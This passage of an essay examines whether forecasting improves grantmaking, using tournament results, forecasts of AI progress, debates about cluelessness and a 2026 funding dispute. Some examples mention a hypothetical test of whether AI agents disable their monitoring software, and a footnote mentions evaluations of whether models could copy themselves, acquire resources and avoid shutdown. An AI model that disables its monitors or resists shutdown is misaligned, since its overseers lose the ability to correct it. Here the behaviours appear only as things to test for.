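Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists scored better. But their record doesn't help us choose between the century-long forecasts, because the two groups gave nearly the same answer. A single event, a nuclear war before 2007, would also have reversed their ranking, giving the specialists a Brier score of 0.85 and the others 0.73.

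We can still check whether forecasts for different periods fit together. If the risk in each period is *f* and stays constant, the risk over *T* periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

The specialists' forecast of a 5% risk per decade compounds to 40% over a century, which matches their forecast for the century. The others' 13% compounds to 75%, but they forecast 42%. This check is rough, because these are group averages and the risk needn't be constant. But a funder can run it on anyone who forecasts existential risk over several periods, without waiting a century for the outcome.

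### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger study aimed to test whether people with good short-term forecasting records hold particular views about long-term risks. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts questions ranging from AI benchmarks in 2024 to human extinction by 2100. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages over four months, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

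The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median estimates. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

A project that removed one hundredth of the total extinction risk would lower that risk by 0.06 percentage points on the experts' estimate and by 0.01 on the superforecasters'. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

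Debate hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they don't expect the results to embarrass them soon. Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane reasons. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, other people's notes were hard to read, and teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

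The experts weren't a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter also suspected that people who volunteer to debate existential risks are unusually open to strange ideas.

The format of the question may matter even more. In a separate survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but the tournament hadn't tested this. Even a tenfold difference would change how AI safety compares with global health, though it would cancel out in a comparison of two AI-safety projects.

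Nobody can score these extinction forecasts, so the institute also asked participants to predict each other's answers. The participants who predicted these answers most accurately gave lower estimates of every risk, and Karger and colleagues found that people very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. These findings are useful, but someone can understand their colleagues' opinions perfectly without learning anything about the future.

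### Short-term accuracy and views of long-term risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of any long-term risk. It measured accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025, which is too few to measure it precisely. With 169 people, chance alone can also easily produce correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction. The result therefore makes a strong link unlikely but does not rule out a weak one.

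Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simple rules such as predicting no change or assuming the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though the median didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation.

Both groups greatly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what AI systems went on to achieve.

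| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts are not necessarily also closer to the truth about AI risk, because their expectation of fast progress made them less accurate on climate technology. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

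Short-term results may also be little help in judging long-term forecasts, because people who disagree about extinction often expect the same things to happen over the next few years. The tournament participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people expect the same events until 2030, those events can't show which of them is right about 2100. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* compares the tournament's long-range forecasts to opinion polls, and the comparison seems fair so far.

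The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find near-term questions that would change their minds. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Their odds differ by a factor of 208. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(event | catastrophe ahead) / P(event | no catastrophe ahead)

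If both sides agree on the last fraction, the event changes both estimates, but their odds still differ by a factor of 208. The odds move closer together only if the two sides disagree about how strongly the event points to catastrophe. A funder that wants to learn from near-term events should therefore ask people on each side, in advance, how each possible result would change their estimate of the risk.

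### More recent forecasts of AI progress

The tournament's AI forecasts predate ChatGPT, but experts have kept underestimating AI since then. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI solved one of these problems in 2026.

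The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups on the panel raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months. But in the same survey, the median expert predicted that, by the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR, an independent evaluator, reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

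People who follow AI closely can do better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 forecasters, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, was 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was too high for a coding benchmark (88%, against a result of 80.9%) and too low for a cybersecurity one (62%, against 82%). They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Those who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later, so once again a year of results gave little evidence about whose longer-term forecasts were right.

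A funder also cannot correct AI forecasts by adjusting them all upwards. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

Forecasts of what a panel will conclude can also be misread. The institute asked its experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030, and their average answer was 23%. It first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the report after readers objected that an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer, while expecting most of the panel to choose another description.

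A funder can still learn something about long-term value from near-term AI forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Nobody can check those two figures against outcomes, but if they are roughly right, evidence of rapid progress should make a funder spend much more on AI safety as a whole. That evidence is less useful for choosing between AI-safety projects, because it raises the value of most of them together.

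The main exception is timing. Suppose the test of whether AI agents disable their monitoring software is worth 1 unit and will be ready soon. A training course is worth 2 units, but only if its graduates start work before companies build dangerously capable models. If *p* is the chance that the models come first, the course has an expected value of 2 × (1 − *p*) units, which is more than the test's when *p* is below 50%. A funder whose estimate of *p* rises from 20% to 40% after reading new forecasts should still choose the course, but should switch to the test if the estimate rises to 60%.

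### Cluelessness

Some philosophers doubt that a funder can tell whether a project does more good than harm in the long run. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes an easy case from a hard one. In the easy case, an act such as helping someone across a road slightly changes the timing of many later events, and could by chance lead to the birth of a tyrant or of someone who stops one. There is no more reason to expect the first than the second, so these possibilities cancel out. In the hard case, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms, with no clear way to weigh them.

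The monitoring test is a good example. Companies might use it to catch dangerous models, or they might release a dangerous model because it passed. Suppose the first would do 3 units of good and the second 2 units of harm, and the chance of the first is *p*. Then

expected value = 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2

The test is worth funding if *p* is above 40%. But if the evidence is compatible with any value of *p* from 30% to 70%, the expected value could be anywhere from −0.5 to +1.5. A better forecast of whether the team will publish on time only makes the expected value larger or smaller in size, and can't show whether it is positive.

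Defenders of ranges think a range is the honest way to describe such evidence, because nothing in the evidence favours 45% over 44%. They also argue that a funder torn between the test and the training course would usually remain torn if the test became $100 cheaper. If the two had seemed exactly equal in value, the discount should have settled the choice.

Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) combines ranges of probabilities with a permissive rule that rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Mogensen argues that once effects on the distant future count, this rule may not even require a donor to prefer a malaria charity to one that grants the wishes of sick children. Anthony DiGiovanni goes further in a series of essays from 2025. People have never thought of many possible consequences of their actions, or have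 only a vague idea of them, and DiGiovanni argues that this leaves an action's overall effect indeterminate, even when its purpose is to reduce existential risk.

Comparing projects by relative value doesn't avoid this problem. A factor that two projects share cancels out of the ratio of their values, but if that factor could be negative, a project that seemed three times as good as the other could do three times as much harm.

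Ranges still allow some comparisons. Suppose a second version of the monitoring test comes with a clear account of what it fails to detect, which reduces the possible harm from 2 units to 1. Its expected value is 4*p* − 1, which is higher than 5*p* − 2 for every *p* below 1. If the extra work costs little, the funder should prefer the second version and doesn't need to settle on a value for *p*.

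The ends of a range are also no easier to justify than a single number. Someone who can't defend 45% probably can't explain why the range starts at 30% rather than 25%, and under the permissive rule that difference can determine which projects a funder may reject. Giving a best estimate and saying how far it might move, as Lewis suggests, conveys much of the same doubt and still lets the funder rank projects.

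### Whether to use probabilities without data

In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, Vaden Masrani argues that people shouldn't give probabilities such as a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI at all. He relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Masrani applies this argument to probabilities as well as to definite predictions.

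This conclusion is too strong. In 1988 and 1997, the nuclear specialists predicted an important part of history up to 25 years ahead and beat a benchmark based on hindsight. People can sometimes foresee who will use existing knowledge, or roughly how well AI will score on a benchmark next year, even though nobody can foresee the content of a discovery.

The objection is also weaker against milestone forecasts, because Masrani exempts conditional predictions and accepts probabilities based on measurements. "If this team gets $150,000, it will publish on time" is a conditional prediction, and a funder can count how often similar teams have published on time. His objection is much stronger against estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe, for which there is no such record.

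Masrani also argues that maximising expected value leads to an infinite regress, because people need some other method to choose the options, probabilities and values before they can do the calculation. They do need one, but the calculation can still be useful, just as an accountant's addition is useful even though the accountant first has to decide what to count.

Mauricio replies that people act on degrees of belief whether or not they write them down, as when they decide to take an umbrella, so they should make those beliefs as accurate as they can. The same is true of grants. Suppose a funder pays for the monitoring test instead of another project that is sure to be worth 0.5 units. If the funder is trying to do the most good, it is acting as if 5p − 2 is greater than 0.5, which means *p* is above 50%. A funder that refuses to state a number still makes that judgement, and makes it harder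 for a colleague to object that 50% is too high.

This is a good reason to write the number down, but it doesn't show that the number is reliable. A clueless funder can agree that it has to choose and still deny that the evidence favours either project. It might then decide on other grounds, such as benefits to people alive today.

The permissive rule can also go wrong if the funder judges each project separately, as the philosopher Adam Elga showed with a pair of bets in 2010. Suppose another project would do 3 units of good if the monitoring test is harmful and 2 units of harm if it is helpful. Each project looks worse than doing nothing at some probabilities in the range, so the funder may reject both, even though funding both is certain to do 1 unit of good. A funder that is unsure whether its projects help or harm should therefore compare whole sets of grants before rejecting any grant.

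## Reports of forecasts changing decisions

Even an accurate forecast is useless to a funder if it doesn't change any grants. Professional forecasters say their forecasts do change decisions, and in 2026 they had to defend that claim publicly.

### The argument over $100 million

For about a year, Marcus Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), he argues that effective altruists have put close to $100 million into forecasting and can't point to any decisions it demonstrably improved, whereas donors to malaria nets can point to about 200,000 lives saved. He says most of the money went to platforms and tools instead of teams answering questions that somebody needed answered. He accepts that forecasting may have been worth trying as a long shot, but says funders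 have to stop backing long shots that don't succeed. He suspects the funding continued because forecasting is fun and has become part of the community's culture.

Abramovitch would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, so he is arguing against his own interest. That makes him more credible, although being good at betting doesn't give him special knowledge of how ministers or grantmakers use forecasts.

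His total is rough because he relied on Open Philanthropy's grant spreadsheets and mistakenly included millions for the Swift Centre, a forecasting group whose director replied that most of its income came from paying clients. Another commenter put the 2025 grants of Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund at $15.9 million. That is 1.6% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving is allocating to catastrophic risks in 2026, so a similar yearly sum would pay for itself if it made those grants 1.6% more valuable. This is a small improvement, but nobody has shown that forecasting achieves it, and much of the fund's work was meant to help governments and other outsiders instead.

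The dispute is mainly about paying organisations to forecast. A grantmaker can write down five predictions about a grant in ten minutes, which costs the funder very little, and this habit could be worthwhile even if every forecasting platform were a waste of money.

Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied after disclosing his interest. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, advised senior US national security officials, and done commissioned research for Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, but he couldn't share most of the details. He also listed public citations of its work, including in the International AI Safety Report, and argued that the institute should fairly be compared with think tanks and other research groups whose influence is diffuse and hard to measure.

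Rosenberg conceded that the impact of forecasting research "has been far from the dream I've long had for it". He wrote that researchers still struggle to find people who forecast AI accurately and to fit conditional forecasts to what decision-makers need. He thought serious efforts to make forecasts useful to decision-makers had mostly begun in the last few years. A Founders Pledge employee who makes forecasting grants, and is sceptical of some of them, also thought it was too early to judge.

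Even if all of Rosenberg's examples are accurate, they mostly show that forecasts influenced decisions, which could be good or bad. One commenter complained that superforecasters in the institute's tournament had put the risk of extinction from AI far too low, so advice based on their views might have made company policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists roughly agree, but this agreement is reassuring only if the specialists are right.

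A better example for funders concerns meat grown from animal cells. One commenter said that research for Open Philanthropy on how hard it would be to make such meat cheaply had "plausibly" moved millions of dollars towards better options, such as campaigns against cages for hens. Here a prediction about technology bears directly on which of two projects to fund. But another commenter wasn't sure the research had moved people's views in the right direction, and neither commenter cited a grant that anyone had made or refused because of it.

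### The request for AI benchmarks

Rosenberg's clearest public example is a request for proposals from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Rosenberg says that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament "partially inspired" the request, that people told the institute so, and that the public write-up cites the tournament. The request offered money for benchmarks that measure how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks. According to Coefficient Giving, the request opened in November 2023. It closed in July 2024, after Open Philanthropy had funded $25 million in grants.

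Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that would help people who disagree about AI to reach agreement, and the write-up cites the tournament in two footnotes as evidence that existing benchmarks wouldn't. The most worried third of participants gave a median 7.5% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected the best AI models to score about 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU by 2030.

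The other footnote cites a follow-up project as evidence that harder tests might do better. Participants forecast whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The worried group's median forecast was 28.3% and the sceptics' was 1%, and the sceptics would become more worried if evaluators reached that conclusion. That is a good reason to fund such tests.

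The write-up never credits the tournament with inspiring the request. It also cites surprisingly fast progress in language models, published criticisms of existing benchmarks and informal conversations with many AI researchers. Ajeya Cotra drafted most of the text. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers who reported the tournament's results, is among the 13 outsiders whom Open Philanthropy thanks for comments on a draft. Like the other 12, he could easily have influenced the request in ways that the footnotes don't show.

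Another reason, which Rosenberg gives but the footnotes don't, is that forecasters expected most existing benchmarks to "saturate" within a few years, with models scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. The forecast scores of 87% and 89% by 2030 are a weak version of that prediction. AI improved much faster than the tournament's participants expected, which strengthened the case for new benchmarks. The forecasts were inaccurate but may still have contributed to a good decision, because what mattered was that the two sides agreed.

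I think the tournament probably did help. The write-up's footnotes show that the people planning the grants had used the results in their reasoning, and the write-up dates from well before the 2026 dispute, so nobody wrote the footnotes to win it. It's less clear how much the tournament helped. Suppose the chance of launching the request was 90% with the tournament and 80% without it. The tournament then moved an expected $2.5 million of the $25 million. If the benchmark grants were 20% more valuable than what the money would otherwise have bought, the tournament's contribution was worth $500,000. I made up both assumptions, and nobody has published better ones.

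At most, the tournament also helped to open a whole area of funding. It didn't help Open Philanthropy choose between the applicants. The request listed the tournament as an example of an ineligible project, since Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks, not studies of expert opinion. Open Philanthropy did grant Metaculus $532,400 through the request, for tournaments comparing language models with people.

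### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving started winding down its Forecasting Fund before Abramovitch published his criticism. It had invited applications for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, and planned to grant about $8–10 million. According to its *Request for Proposals*, applications closed in early February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving added that it was winding down the fund and would probably support fewer projects than announced. The fund closed on 30 March.

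Neither the notice about applications nor Coefficient Giving's notice about the closure gives a reason. The organisation still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as its AI fund.

Coefficient Giving may have closed its forecasting fund for several reasons, including a change of staff or a view that forecasting grants belong beside the work they are meant to inform, so the closure doesn't necessarily mean it concluded that forecasting doesn't work. Nor is the closure evidence against grantmakers making their own predictions, a practice Coefficient Giving has kept. One commenter on Abramovitch's post welcomed the change because forecasting projects would now presumably have to meet the same criteria as the other grants in each fund. An AI-forecasting project would then compete with AI-safety research for the same money. Abramovitch was glad that the fund had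 closed but still expected Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million of forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027.

### Why decision-makers ignore forecasts

Critics had raised the same doubts two years earlier, when Tereick announced the forecasting programme. One commenter thought that thousands of effective altruists knew forecasting mainly through competitions "optimised for their enjoyment", where players care about the leaderboard and rarely hear whether anyone read the resulting report or what choices its readers had. Another, who wanted more work aimed at decision-makers, said that the questions policymakers need answered are usually more boring and probably shouldn't be public.

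A forecasting question can be enjoyable and on an important subject but still be useless for making decisions. An official who is told that Vladimir Putin has a 26% chance of losing power within two years may reasonably ask what to do about it. Coefficient Giving makes a similar point about elections in its request for AI forecasting tools. Learning that a candidate's chances have risen from 45% to 60% won't lead most people to do anything differently, but a forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax could help someone decide on the tax.

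Even when a forecast does bear on a choice, a small improvement in it rarely matters. The Founders Pledge employee knew of no important institution that would usefully respond to 65% differently from 63%. We can put a rough value on the difference. Suppose a project is worth $1 million if it succeeds and nothing otherwise, and its cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million. The funder backs it when the expected value exceeds the cost. If better research moves the forecast from *p* to *q*, the decision changes only when the cost lies between the two expected values, and the average gain is

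gain = $1 million × (q − p)² / 2

Revising a probability estimate from 63% to 65% is worth $200, while revising it from 40% to 65% is worth $31,250. A funder should therefore spend its forecasting budget on proposals where its estimate might be badly wrong and a better one could change its decision.

Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, says that prediction markets "struggle to be connected to real world decisions". Buying shares in a new company is also a bet that it will succeed, but that bet funds the company. Sempere discloses that a grant related to his newsletter won't be renewed, which gives him some reason to be disappointed with forecasting funders.

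Organisations may ignore forecasts because they don't want to know what they show. The founder of Cultivate Labs, who has run forecasting systems for more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks since 2006, said that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or managers didn't use the results, never because the forecasts weren't accurate enough. He described managers who welcomed forecasts that supported their plans but ignored accurate ones about delayed products or overspent budgets, because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

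This is plausible, and he has seen far more organisations than most people in the dispute. But he sells forecasting systems, and this explanation conveniently blames the customer. People also remember ignored warnings better when they came true, and a client who never checks accuracy won't cancel over poor accuracy. Still, a commenter on Tereick's announcement described incentives that would produce the same behaviour. An executive who pays for good forecasts gets only a small share of any rise in the company's value, but may bear all the embarrassment if they prove him wrong.

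Grantmakers face a milder form of this problem. An investigator who has spent two months on a proposal won't welcome a colleague's forecast that it will fail. The founder of Cultivate Labs suggests that leaders agree in advance how a forecast will affect a decision. A committee considering the test of whether AI agents disable their monitoring software could agree to fund it only if independent forecasters give at least a 12% chance that a leading company will adopt the test. The forecast would then be hard to ignore, though the proposal's supporters shouldn't choose the forecasters or write the question.

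He also came to think that forecasts work better as part of a broader account of what might happen than as bare numbers, because senior people think in terms of a few possible futures. When the Founders Pledge employee investigated a grant to set up forecasting at a security think tank, almost everyone consulted thought the number was close to a side effect, and that the benefit came from writing a clear question, breaking the reasoning into parts and finding out where people disagreed. Reviewers could do all of this without stating a probability. They may do it less carefully when they don't have to commit to a number, but nobody in the dispute had evidence on whether they do.

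### What these reports can establish

Almost everyone who reported a success in 2026 worked in forecasting. Abramovitch told Rosenberg that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it. Their reports may still be true, since they are also the people most likely to know what happened, and several of them criticised how the money had been spent.

Paying clients provide somewhat more independent evidence, because they presumably expected to get something for their money. The Swift Centre says that its clients have included leading AI companies and that it was advising a British minister's team. But an organisation may hire forecasters to make an existing decision look rigorous. A lack of clients wouldn't prove much either, because executives' incentives may discourage them from hiring forecasters.

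A bigger problem is that nobody knows what the decision-makers would have done without the forecasts. An official who asks for a forecast about a policy is already thinking about changing it. If the policy then changes, the forecaster will remember having influenced it, and the official may agree out of politeness. The reports also omit the total number of engagements. Without it, readers can't judge whether three changed decisions is impressive (out of five, say) or disappointing (out of 150).

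Secrecy makes all of this harder to check. Governments and AI companies have good reasons for it, and Rosenberg says that the institute shares its confidential cases with its funders, who assess their value. But those funders chose to pay for the work, so they are also judging their own grants. Abramovitch offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and said he might change his mind. That would be a good start, provided that the outsider could talk to the decision-makers and picked cases at random from a full list, so that the institute couldn't show only its best ones.

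### Counting the money that forecasts affect

Eva Vivalt, an economist who helps to run the Social Science Prediction Platform, suggested measuring the effect in money. An organisation would first track what share of its spending goes through teams that use forecasts, then estimate how much the forecasts improve those decisions:

value of forecasts = total spending × share informed × proportional improvement

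Vivalt said she could think of organisations interested in forecasts that together spend more than $100 billion a year. If forecasts informed 1% of that spending and made that share 1% more valuable, they would be worth $10 million a year. Abramovitch distrusted multiplying a big number by a small percentage. Vivalt agreed in general, but replied that the first percentage is a share of spending that an organisation can track, not a guess at a tiny probability. She is right about that, but the second percentage is still a guess. She also expects the vast majority of interested organisations to do nothing substantive with forecasts.

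In her own work, Vivalt uses forecasts to decide how many people to include in an experiment. The number needed depends on the expected size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 390 people in each of two groups. For an effect of 0.1, it needs about 1,570. She says she would no longer run an experiment without using forecasts in this calculation.

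The researcher must first correct the forecasts, though. *Forecasting Social Science* (Vivalt and DellaVigna, 2026) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects on the platform, 66 of which had results, and found that forecasters overestimate effects on average. A researcher who believed a forecast of 0.2 when the true effect was 0.1 would recruit only a quarter of the people needed. Vivalt reports that averaging forecasts reduced the mean squared error by about 60%, and that small adjustments removed about 60% of the remaining error.

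A grantmaker could apply her method by keeping a log. Before opening the forecasts for a proposal, each decision-maker would write down whether to fund it and how much to give, then record any change afterwards. Suppose forecasts change the decision on 10 of 200 proposals, each for $150,000. The forecasts have affected $1.5 million of the $30 million requested. If later evaluators judge that the changes made this money 20% more valuable, the forecasts were worth $300,000, or $1,500 per proposal. The evaluators would need to examine only the ten changed decisions, though they would have to guess what any rejected projects would have achieved.

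The log would miss forecasts that people had already heard about, and a decision-maker who knows about the log might change a few decisions to look open-minded. A randomised trial would avoid some of these problems. Vivalt said she was working on one about how forecasts affect decisions, and knew of no others. She didn't describe its design or say when she expected results. If it covers experiments in economics, later data could show whether the changed decisions were better. The trial could show AI-safety funders how often people act on a forecast, but they would still need their own evidence that acting on it leads to better grants.
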